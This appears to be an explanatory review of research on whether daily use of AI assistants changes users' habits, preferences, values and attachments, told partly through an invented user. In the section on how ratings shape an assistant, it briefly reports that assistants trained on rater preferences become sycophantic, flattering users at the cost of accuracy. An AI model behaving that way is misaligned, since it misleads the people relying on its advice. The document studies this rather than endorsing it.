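# How daily use of AI assistants may change users' values and habits

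## What it means for an assistant to change a user's values or habits

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to write, look things up and get advice, and many do so every day. Most research on assistants examines how well they help with the task at hand, such as whether the answer is right or the work goes faster. A smaller and newer body of work examines whether a year of asking assistants questions, accepting their answers and delegating work to them changes a person's habits, preferences, values or character.

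Joan, an invented but ordinary user, runs the office of a small building firm. In January she asks an assistant to soften a letter to a client who pays late. It works, and by March she pastes in every message longer than a few lines. In the spring she starts asking for advice on how to word a complaint to the school and what to say to a brother who wants to borrow money again. By autumn she also brings it small dilemmas, such as whether to tell her employer that a colleague pads his hours. She used to ring her friend Carol about those. In December she opens the assistant before she has decided what she wants to say.

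Each of these steps is small, but there are many of them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had requested their own data under European data protection law and donated it. The histories covered 714 days on average and held about 2,750 exchanges each (one message and one reply), or roughly 1,400 a year. In 18.3% of exchanges, the person followed a direction that the model had proposed, which works out to about 250 times in an average year. The participants were fairly committed users, though, because the study included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

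### Four things that might change

Suppose Carol complains that the assistant has changed Joan. She could mean at least four different things.

Joan could mean a habit, which is a learned link that makes a situation trigger an action without a fresh decision. For her, a blank message now triggers opening the assistant. Psychologists usually estimate that a habit takes weeks or months of repetition to form, though this varies widely between people and actions. Joan can have this habit without liking it or even noticing it.

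A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, here the assistant over Carol. Preferences can change much faster than habits. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random. Five minutes of conversation with the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including people who had asked for a human. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that experience with one option makes people more likely to choose it again. What people report right after a pleasant chat may not last, but the same team also followed 981 people over 28 days of short daily conversations. Preferences again moved toward AI and away from humans, though only when the conversations turned personal.

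A value is a goal, such as achievement or loyalty, that guides choices across many situations. Joan will probably always care about both her brother and her savings, but her value priorities, meaning the relative weight she gives to each at a given time, can shift. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) distinguishes two speeds of change. A person's overall ranking of values usually changes over years, while the priorities active during a particular judgement respond to the situation. In the paper's experiment, 200 US adults wrote advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. On a values questionnaire straight afterwards, those who had talked with an assistant gave more weight to personal concerns, mainly achievement and power,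 relative to social ones. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to near zero. It therefore matters whether a claim that assistants change people's values refers to a brief shift like this one or to a lasting change in outlook.

Finally, character traits are stable dispositions to notice, feel, judge and act in a certain way. Good traits, such as honesty or patience, are virtues. In Joan's case, the trait might be her ability to tell her brother no, kindly and to his face. Most people who write about character expect it to change over years. Aristotle held that people acquire it by practice, which is the main reason to suspect that daily use of anything could affect it.

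Habits, preferences, values and character can change independently. Joan may reach for the assistant at eleven at night out of habit and still prefer Carol. She may value honesty as much as ever but practise it less, because the assistant's drafts handle the awkward part. The change may also be for the better, since a year of seeing her letters rewritten could make her a clearer or more patient writer. People who worry about assistants often reason from a change in habits to changes in preferences, values and character. Each step needs its own evidence, and even good data on habits are weak evidence about character.

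### Influence without persuasion

In persuasion, somebody wants another person to reach a particular conclusion. Much of the research on AI influence tests persuasion with a model that researchers have set up to favour one side of a debate. Cumulative influence is a change in a person produced by many interactions, each too small to notice or matter alone. Unlike persuasion, it can happen without anyone wanting the result.

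The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is useful because it tests for influence without deliberate persuasion. Their instructions to the models named no values and forbade them to recommend an action or settle the dilemma, yet participants' priorities still shifted. One plausible reason is that any reply has to include some considerations, leave out others, and give some more space than the rest, so it emphasizes some considerations even when it recommends nothing.

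Still, the result shows influence without persuasion in only one conversation, so it does not establish that the influence accumulates. Small shifts add up only if they go in the same direction often enough not to cancel out and each has a lasting effect. The shifts after ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were closely parallel, which suggests that the first condition could be met. The second looks less likely, since the effect had almost disappeared by the next task. However, a trial with 200 people could not have detected a lasting shift of, say, a hundredth of the normal spread between people. If a shift of that size remained after each conversation and never faded, it would add up to a large change over a year of daily use.

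The distinction also affects what anyone can do about such a change. A critic can read a persuasive message and object to it, but could not identify any single reply in Joan's year as the cause.

The assistant may also have had no effect. Suppose Carol moved to another city in July and the building firm had a bad autumn. Joan would then have rung Carol less and worried more about money even without the assistant. To say that the assistant caused a change is to say that Joan would have turned out differently without it, which nobody can observe. The products also change. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with much of the rise coming after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The rise alone doesn't show whether people became more willing to follow suggestions or newer models simply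 made more of them.

### How many people use assistants daily, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about a quarter use a chatbot every day and about half never use one. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts the daily share at 24%, ranging from 34% of people aged 30 to 49 down to 7% of those aged 65 and over. Two-thirds of daily users, or 16% of all adults, use one several times a day or more.

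British figures need more care because the surveys count different things. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 54% of adults use AI tools, but that figure includes people who don't use them daily. The UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months and that 35% of those users did so at least daily, or about a fifth of all adults. A smaller poll of 1,427 people, Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*, put daily use at 21%. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a somewhat higher figure, with a quarter of people who had ever tried a chatbot using one daily. But its participants came from an online panel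 on which 93% had tried one, so they probably use chatbots more than the UK population as a whole.

People use AI assistants mostly for mundane things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated classifier to sort a sample of conversations by topic, and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80%. Use outside work grew faster than use for work, rising from 53% of messages to more than 70% by July 2025. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of that sample at over 1.1 million conversations and cites 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for information and 23.9% for writing. Relationships and personal reflection account for just 1.9% of messages.

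That last number seems to conflict with the surveys. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of people who use chatbots at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support. Part of the gap comes from wording, because their category includes help with important decisions. DSIT asked more narrowly about emotional or relationship issues and got 10% of users. Most of the remaining gap arises because the surveys count people, while the last number counts messages. If Joan sends 1,400 messages a year and 1.9% of them are about relationships or herself, that is about 27 messages, or one a fortnight. Those messages may still be a large part of all the advice she gets on such things.

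### How ratings shape an assistant

Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text. They then show people pairs of replies to the same request, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a second model that predicts what raters will prefer. Finally, they adjust the assistant to give more of the replies that the second model predicts raters will prefer. Many developers now add feedback from users and ratings by other AI models, which are given written guidelines. In each case, replies that the evaluators like become more common.

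A rater judges a reply within minutes of reading it, so the rating contains no information about Joan in December. The rating can also reward the wrong thing in the moment, such as sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most people given a choice of response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not for the quality of its advice.

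### Trials, effect sizes and odds ratios

If a survey found that daily users of assistants are lonelier than other people, it would not show whether the assistant made them lonely or whether lonely people use assistants more. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to groups. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause.

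Zhao and colleagues ran a trial, known as a deactivation experiment, with 625 active ChatGPT users. They blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for a single day in the other, and loneliness fell further in the two-week group. The design is limited because participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes anyone too attached to stop for that amount. Also, going two weeks without an assistant does not simply reverse the effects of using one for two years.

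A trial also tests only the comparisons built into it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the models used personal information about the user and others did not. Several changes, including how close people felt to the AI, came more from repeated exposure than from personalisation. But because everyone in the trial talked to a model, the design cannot separate the effect of repeated exposure from the effect of spending five days thinking about one's relationships.

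Researchers usually report the results of such trials as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores normally spread. The largest shift that Rahman and colleagues measured was 0.43 points on their questionnaire. Dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.84 points gives d = 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, about 70 in 100 of the people who talked with the assistant would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 in 100 if there were no effect. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the deactivation experiment, so by the same calculation about 54 in 100 people would be less lonely than the comparison group's average. An effect that small is impossible to notice in any one person, though it may still matter across millions of people.

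For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio instead. Suppose 20 of 100 people in a comparison group would take a personal problem to an AI, compared with 40 of 100 people after a month of daily use. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the comparison group and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, among the daily users. Dividing 0.67 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Reading 2.7 as "2.7 times as likely" overstates the effect, because the share of people who would take a problem to an AI is only twice as high among the daily users.

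Joan's year raises three questions that apply to daily use in general. When people consult an assistant every day, do their habits, preferences, values and character all change, or only some of these? How could anyone know, when the changes may take years and the trials last days or weeks? And what should developers aim for, given that even a reply that recommends nothing can influence the reader?

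## How repeated use becomes a habit

In January, Joan deliberately opened the assistant to soften one letter, and it helped. By December, a blank message was enough to make her open it. She never decided to form this habit. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how deliberate actions become habitual, though most of it comes from studies of snacking, exercise and rats.

### From a choice to a trigger

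A habit usually starts with a goal, as Wood and Neal explain in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (2007). Someone does something that gets them what they want, and later repeats the action in the same circumstances. Those circumstances are the cue, which can be a place, a person who is usually there, or the preceding action. The repeated action is the response, and getting what they wanted is the reward. Each rewarded repetition slightly strengthens the association between cue and response in procedural memory, which also stores skills such as riding a bicycle.

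After enough repetitions, the cue brings the response to mind by itself, and the person usually carries it out without thinking about the original goal. Wood and Neal give the example of someone who buys a newspaper each morning with their coffee. At first the buyer wants the news or a way to pass the time. Months later, seeing the barista is enough to prompt the purchase, even when the buyer has no time to fill.

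Psychologists are less sure how a cue gets a person to act. It may work by association, as when getting into a car makes a driver reach for the seat belt. Or some of the reward's value may attach to the cue, so that the cue makes the person want to act. In one experiment that Wood and Neal describe, a light signaled to monkeys that pressing a lever would bring juice. Early in training, the monkeys' dopamine activity rose after the juice arrived, but after several days it rose when the light came on. When Joan sees a difficult message, the first mechanism would send her hand to the icon, and the second would give her a flicker of relief at the thought of help. Wood and Neal thought both mechanisms might operate.

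### How to tell a habit from a choice

A person can do something often and quickly without it being a habit. For example, someone might open an assistant twenty times a day because they decide each time that it would be useful. Researchers distinguish habits from deliberate choices with a devaluation test. They train a rat to press a bar for food pellets, then make the pellets worthless to it by feeding it until it is full or pairing the pellets with a toxin. They then return the rat to the bar but give it no pellets, so that it cannot learn anything new from the outcome. A rat that was pressing to get food soon stops, while a rat with much longer training keeps pressing. Wood and Rünger (2016), in *Psychology of Habit*, treat this insensitivity to the outcome as the most important evidence that a habit has formed.

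Researchers gave people in a cinema popcorn so stale that they disliked it. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it than those with a weak habit. When the researchers showed music videos in a campus meeting room instead, people with the same strong habit ate very little. They disliked the stale popcorn in both places, but only the cinema contained the cue for their habit.

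Some psychologists think that goals still drive habitual behaviour, only automatically. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss the case of a professor who walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. On most modern accounts, the familiar path triggered the walk. If goals drive habits, the surroundings instead activate a goal (getting to the office), which activates the usual way of reaching it. Wood and Neal object mainly that automatic goals should produce flexible behaviour, because any open door serves the goal, whereas habits produce the same action each time. Part of the disagreement may come from studying habits of different strengths. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2012) found that goals automatically influence moderate habits but not strong ones.

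Joan would behave differently under the two accounts. If her goal of getting the wording right has become automatic, she should be about as ready to copy an old letter as to open the assistant. If opening the assistant is a habit, she will do it even when the message needs only the word "yes". An experimenter could test this by telling people that certain recipients will never see the assistant's draft, then counting who asks for one anyway. The large studies of usage logs include no such test. Some Claude users say they sometimes use AI out of habit, but people are mostly unaware of the cues that trigger their habits, so these self-reports are only suggestive.

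### How long it takes

The best-known estimate of how long a habit takes to form comes from *How are habits formed* by Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010). They recruited 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students, and asked each to pick a healthy action and do it once a day, cued by a regular daily event. Participants chose actions such as eating fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. For 84 days, they logged whether they had done the action and rated statements such as "I do it without thinking". Seven of the ratings were combined into an automaticity score from 0 to 42.

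The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

y = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here y is automaticity on day x, a is the ceiling that the person's score approaches, b is the distance between the ceiling and the starting score, and c sets how fast that distance closes. The curve never reaches its ceiling, so the researchers measured the time taken to reach 95% of it.

The median values were a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042. A person with these values starts at a score of 35 − 30 = 5. The score rises ten points, to about 15, in the first ten days, but by less than one point between day 60 and day 70. The target is 95% of 35, or 33.25, which is 1.75 below 35. Setting 30·e^(−0.042x) equal to 1.75 gives x = ln(30/1.75)/0.042, or about 68 days. Lally and colleagues reported a median of 66 days. The two figures differ slightly because the median of each value can come from a different person. Missing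 a single day lowered the score by only 0.29 points on average and had no lasting effect.

The figure of 66 days, which many people now quote as the time it takes to form a habit, rests on limited evidence. Of the 82 people who supplied enough data, the curve fitted only 39 well. Their times ranged from 18 to 254 days, and the longer times are extrapolations because the study lasted 84 days. In 2023 Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews research plans before the results are known, accepted a plan for a multi-centre replication. According to the plan, nobody had replicated the study by then. The scores also measure how automatic an action feels, not whether it would pass a devaluation test.

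Later research has found a wider range of times for forming a habit. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants, but only four of the studies reported how long habits took to form. Two gave medians, of 59 and 66 days. The other two gave averages, which ranged from 91 to 154 days. The 154-day average was for an evening stretching routine, and the same routine took an average of 106 days in the morning. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Singh and colleagues rated most of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

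Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation*, used over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of handwashing in hospitals, instead of questionnaires. The data came from more than 30,000 gym members, whom the researchers tracked over four years, and more than 3,000 hospital workers, according to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*. For each person, a machine-learning model predicted behaviour from context, such as the day of the week. The researchers took rising predictability as a sign that a habit was forming. By that measure, gym habits typically took months to form and handwashing habits took weeks. Predictability is an imperfect measure of habit, though, because someone whose only free evening is Monday may go to the gym very predictably without having a habit.

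No single number holds, partly because days are a poor measure of practice. Hospital workers wash their hands many times a shift, while most people go to the gym a few times a week at best, so they get very different amounts of practice in the same number of weeks. The kind of action matters too. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, a survey covering 25 everyday behaviours, people rated exercise as the most complex and handwashing as one of the simplest. For the four behaviours that the researchers examined individually, doing them often and in a stable setting was associated with higher automaticity. In the study by Lally and colleagues, exercise took a median of 91 days and drinking water 59, although the groups were too small to rule out chance. Researchers also use different criteria for when a habit has formed. A person whose automaticity levels off at a low level can reach 95% of that level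 quickly and still have a weak habit.

Opening an assistant takes one tap, so it should become a habit relatively quickly if the occasions come often enough. The ChatGPT users who donated their histories to Karnam and colleagues started about 460 conversations each, roughly two every three days. They probably opened the app more often than that, since people return to old conversations. Still, many users may repeat the action less often than Lally's volunteers ate fruit, and the occasions are far more varied.

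### Habit as demand

Economists use "habit" more loosely, to mean that using something now increases how much a person will use it later. In a simple model, each person has a stock of habit, S, which grows with use and fades over time. Suppose Joan's use in a given week is x = k + gS, where k is how much she would use the assistant that week without any habit, and g is how much each unit of habit adds. Her stock the following week is r(S + x), where r is the fraction that remains.

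With the invented values k = 14, g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, Joan settles at 20 uses a week, of which 6 come from habit. If she then spends a week without a phone signal, her stock falls from 20 to 10. She uses the assistant 17 times in the week she returns and about 18 times the week after, gradually moving back towards 20. If g were zero, she would return straight to her usual number. Lower use after a temporary interruption has ended is therefore evidence of habit in this sense.

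In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) applied this idea to social media. Their 2020 experiment followed roughly 2,000 American adults and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One intervention gave people a temporary incentive to use these less, and their use stayed lower after the incentive ended. The other let people set limits on their own future screen time. That also cut use substantially, which is hard to explain unless people expected to use their phones more than they wanted to. Participants seemed to take little account of how scrolling today would lead them to scroll more tomorrow. From the results and their model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

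The 31% figure shouldn't be applied to assistants, because a feed has no natural end, whereas most requests to an assistant end once the task, such as writing a letter, is done. There is weak evidence of the same persistence, as people who gave up assistants for two weeks in the trial by Zhao and colleagues reported using them less afterwards. But the economists' definition of habit doesn't specify why past use matters. Joan has become better at wording requests, and the assistant may have stored details about her firm. Both make her next use more worthwhile, so both would appear as habit in a demand model, even if she makes a fresh decision every time.

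### What triggers the use of an assistant

Usage logs record what people typed but not what made them open the app, so any list of cues is an extrapolation from habit theory. The most likely cues are moments when someone is slightly stuck, such as facing a blank page, an awkward email, an error message, or a doubt about whether a rash needs a doctor. The user gets a reward within seconds, which may be relief as much as information.

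Using an assistant is less likely to become habitual than opening the app. Wood and Rünger describe rats that could press a lever for sucrose or pull a chain for a food pellet. Even after long training, the rats remained sensitive to the value of each reward, apparently because they kept having to choose. People who plan during a repeated task are also less likely to form habits. Describing a quarrel to an assistant and judging its reply both take some planning. Exercise researchers distinguish between starting a workout out of habit and going through it out of habit, and the same distinction probably applies here. Joan may open the assistant automatically and then think quite hard about what to ask.

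An assistant also differs from most objects of habit because many cues can prompt people to use it, whereas a seat belt has only one. The number of cues may matter, even though habit theory treats each pairing of cue and response as a separate link, so that a habit of drafting emails with an assistant should not by itself make anyone bring it a moral dilemma. Wood and Rünger report that repeatedly activating one response makes the alternatives harder to bring to mind. In experiments on travel choices, people with a strong habit of cycling or driving looked at less information and considered fewer options. If the assistant becomes Joan's first thought for letters, money and family, she could become less likely to think of Carol, the old files or sleeping on it, each in its own area.

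The cues are also unusually portable, because a doubt can arise anywhere. Wood and Neal cite a study which found that when students moved to a new university, their everyday habits broke down where the move had changed the surroundings that triggered them. But if Joan changed jobs, she would still face a blank message on her first morning, with the same app on her phone. Moving house or changing jobs gives people a chance to drop many old habits. It might help less with this one, but researchers have yet to test that.

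### How settled people's use becomes

The largest study to follow individual users found that they changed little. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed 812,650 conversations by 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. It excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most of the sample would be new. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks over the period, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. This shift came mostly from new arrivals, who behaved differently from earlier ones from the start, rather than from people learning to use the tool for more. Individuals' messages became only 6–10% more complex over their time on Copilot, while the change across the whole population was about three times as large.

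Heavy users were already asking for different things than light users in their early conversations, so practice alone does not explain the difference between them. Over time, users at every level of activity narrowed their range, with 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. This is what one would expect if people try several uses, keep the ones that work and stop looking for others. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that averages could hide individuals who moved in opposite directions. They call habits "sticky" because patterns of use were stable, but that stability could come from a job with the same tasks every week as easily as from cue-triggered habits.

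Wording seems to settle even faster. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of 7,955 people in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and separated the task from the phrases around it. People settled on their phrasing within the first three to five conversations, and phrases they used early recurred 5 to 50 times more often. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again. It is unclear from the logs whether early phrasing causes later phrasing or whether people arrive with a way of writing. WildChat is also an unrepresentative sample, with many unusually proficient users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its less active users broadened their range of tasks over time.

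The data donors studied by Karnam and colleagues also broadened their range of topics. The researchers measured each person's range with Shannon diversity, which rises with the number of topics and with how evenly conversations are spread among them. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the measure uses natural logarithms, that is equivalent to going from fewer than three equally common topics to between five and six. Compared with conversations on the older GPT-3.5, those on GPT-4o included a third more about health and about half as many about programming.

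These findings conflict less than they seem to. Karnam and colleagues selected people who had kept using ChatGPT for months or years, while the Copilot sample covered six months and deliberately included people who used it only once or twice. New arrivals probably don't explain much of the broadening, because the average donor had been active for almost two years and so had probably started before May 2024. But the product changed, and topics became markedly more diverse after the release of GPT-4o, which could talk aloud and handle images. People had also experimented again after the move to GPT-4, so it is plausible that their use settles quickly and stays settled until the assistant changes. If so, a year of daily use would add new cues mainly after new releases rather than steadily.

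### Why a habit is not yet a value

Even if Joan's habit passed every test in this literature, it would not follow that her values had changed. A strong habit is recognisable because it continues regardless of what the person currently wants, as it did for the people who ate stale popcorn without having come to value it.

One way the habit might spread from a single action to Joan's broader goals and values is through how she explains her own behaviour. People are largely unaware of the cue that triggers a habit, so they tend to infer from what they do often that they must have wanted to do it. Wood and Rünger report that people with stronger habits were more certain of their intentions and more inclined to see goals behind their behaviour, although their goals predicted that behaviour less well. Familiar actions also feel easy, and people tend to like what feels easy. Joan might notice that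 she always checks with the assistant before answering her brother and conclude that she is someone who puts careful wording, or her savings, ahead of family warmth.

Even that would only be a belief about herself. It would become a change in values if she began to act on it without the old cue, for example by being cooler with her brother at dinner with no phone on the table. Habit research supports the first step, in which people mistake a habit for a goal, but the goals in those studies concern the repeated behaviour itself and are much narrower than loyalty or achievement. The same mistake can also mislead surveys of users. People who say they consult an assistant because they value good advice may have arrived at that explanation after the habit formed.

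## How daily use changes whom people turn to

By autumn, Joan was bringing her small dilemmas to the assistant and had stopped ringing Carol about them. A habit of opening an app doesn't explain why she stopped, since she could have done both. The assistant may have made her less likely to turn to a friend, or it may have provided support she already lacked.

### Why one conversation makes the next likelier

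Using an assistant could become path dependent, meaning that early use makes later use more likely, in several ways. People who expect little of an assistant may try it and find it better than they thought. The first use also makes the next one easier. And when people take a problem to the assistant instead of a friend, the friend doesn't hear about it. After a few months the friend has lost track of the story, so calling her about it takes a long explanation.

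The best direct evidence is that using an AI corrects people's low expectations of it. Before any conversation, Shi and colleagues asked people what they expected from an AI and from a human they didn't know. On average, people expected the human to be more supportive (d = 0.43) but also more judgemental (d = 0.71). Five minutes with an AI then raised their rating of its emotional support by d = 0.91. Afterwards, even people who had asked for a human rated the AI's support about as highly as those who had asked for an AI had rated it beforehand.

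People who talked to a human stranger found them much less judgemental than they had feared (d = 1.02), but no more supportive than they had expected. Those who had asked for a human got less support than they had hoped for. This may be partly because the human listeners wrote about 15 words per turn, while the AI wrote about 57.

### What five minutes changed

The researchers ran this experiment twice, once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Opus 4.6, and gave the AI and the human listeners the same instruction to be supportive. Afterwards, they asked participants whom they would want to talk to the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human (an odds ratio of about 2.8).

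The group counts suggest that people's preferences shifted more toward humans than toward AI. Among people who went on to talk to an AI, 67.7% had initially asked for one, and the share choosing an AI rose by only two or three points afterward. Among those who went on to talk to a human, 62.2% had initially asked for an AI, and that share fell by almost 17 points. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions. Still, path dependence seems to apply to talking with people as well as with AI.

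A trial with students suggests the same. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting a first-year student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Those who texted another student were the most likely to continue after the study ended.

A small calculation shows how far such a process could go. Suppose that each choice depends only on the previous conversation, with the probabilities from the experiment, and that people always get the partner they choose. If p is the share of conversations that go to an AI, then in the long run

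p = 0.701p + 0.455(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.60. The process settles slightly below the 65% who asked for an AI at the start, so path dependence alone doesn't drive people steadily towards machines. Now suppose that a human is free only half the times that someone wants one, and that the person talks to an AI instead. The AI's share of conversations rises to 83%, while the share of people who would choose an AI rises only to about 66%. On these assumptions, the main influence on whom people talk to is who is available at eleven at night, and their preferences follow some way behind.

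The calculation is only an illustration. The twentieth conversation probably changes people less than the first, and the human in these experiments was a stranger, while Joan would otherwise talk to a friend of many years.

### A month of daily conversations

The 28-day study that the same team ran with OpenAI did not limit the human option to strangers, which made a large difference to the starting point. On the first day, 82.1% of the 981 participants chose a human for talking about personal issues and 25.4% chose an AI (they could choose both). By day 28, 76.5% chose a human and 31.9% chose an AI.

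Everyone used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly gave people personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, and the results depended heavily on which they got:

| Daily topic | Chose an AI, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

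The study had no group without AI, so the overall change could partly reflect something else that happened that month, including answering surveys about AI. The comparison between topics is more informative. People with non-personal topics had the same daily reminder to open ChatGPT as everyone else, yet their preferences barely moved, so daily use alone seems not to be enough to change them. After adjustment for starting preferences, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high with personal topics as with non-personal ones, and 2.25 times as high with a free choice of topic. Only the group with personal topics had a clearly larger fall in preference for humans than the non-personal group.

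The free-choice group came closest to ordinary use. Less than a tenth of its conversations were for emotional support, but its preference for AI still rose by 9.5 points.

In the table, the groups already differed on the first day, by 31.6% to 20.2%, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups of around 330 people. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so those who remained in each group may not have been fully comparable. Adjusting for starting preferences helps, but it can't remove every difference between the groups.

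People in the personal group also talked about themselves far more than most users do. In four weeks, they had about as many conversations as Joan sends personal messages in a year. Their month may resemble several years of her use if the number of conversations matters, but we may learn little about her from it if the pace matters.

Shi and colleagues also examined which behaviours in the conversations were associated with the change. The more often ChatGPT validated a person's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose an AI at the end, with an odds ratio of 1.98 for each standard deviation. Twelve of the thirteen behaviours they counted, including people sharing their problems, showed the same pattern. But someone who shares more problems will also receive more validation, so it's hard to tell which of the two matters.

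*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported four other outcomes from the same trial: loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. It found no significant effect on any of these from the topic, or from whether people typed or used one of two voice modes. The topics that shifted people's stated preferences thus had no detectable effect on how much they socialised. Perhaps preferences change first and behaviour follows later, or perhaps it is just easier to state a new preference than to stop seeing a friend.

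People who used the chatbot more did have consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no significant effect on social health or relationships over 21 days, although with 183 participants they could easily have missed a small one.

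### Wanting it more and liking it less

The assistant's style may matter as well as the topic. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, behaved as though it wanted a relationship. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with humour, displays of emotion and interest in the user. Adding this pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Users couldn't undo this change by talking to the model, as they can with a written instruction to be friendly.

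In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of an AI assistant, from very cold to very warm. They talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their emotional lives or UK policy.

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but they began to diverge in this trial. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth. People's sadness at finishing the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the end of the study more than steadily growing attachment.

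In the trial, people who had used a warm version for a month rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than people who had used a cold version. Emotional topics raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with policy topics. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to one of the same models in a single session, and a month later neither warmth nor topic had made a detectable difference. Lasting changes in these intentions seem to require repeated use.

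People were most attached to the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway in warmth between unaltered Llama and the moderately warm version.

The researchers also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, roughly one more person showed this pattern. The effect is small, and the pattern is not enough to diagnose dependency.

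The warm versions brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. The emotional group ended up about as well as people in a separate trial who had talked to an AI only once, while the policy group ended up better. This comparison is weak because people were not randomly allocated between the two trials. If it holds, a month of emotional conversations did no harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

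### Does it matter whether the assistant remembers?

Memory seems to explain less of this attachment than one might expect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this more directly in their five-day trial, which compared a model without personal information, one that received summaries of earlier sessions, and one that received a profile from a long questionnaire. Closeness to the model grew at much the same rate in all three groups, as did its perceived usefulness. People also became more willing to follow the model's advice, although those whose model had a profile were more wary at first and then caught up.

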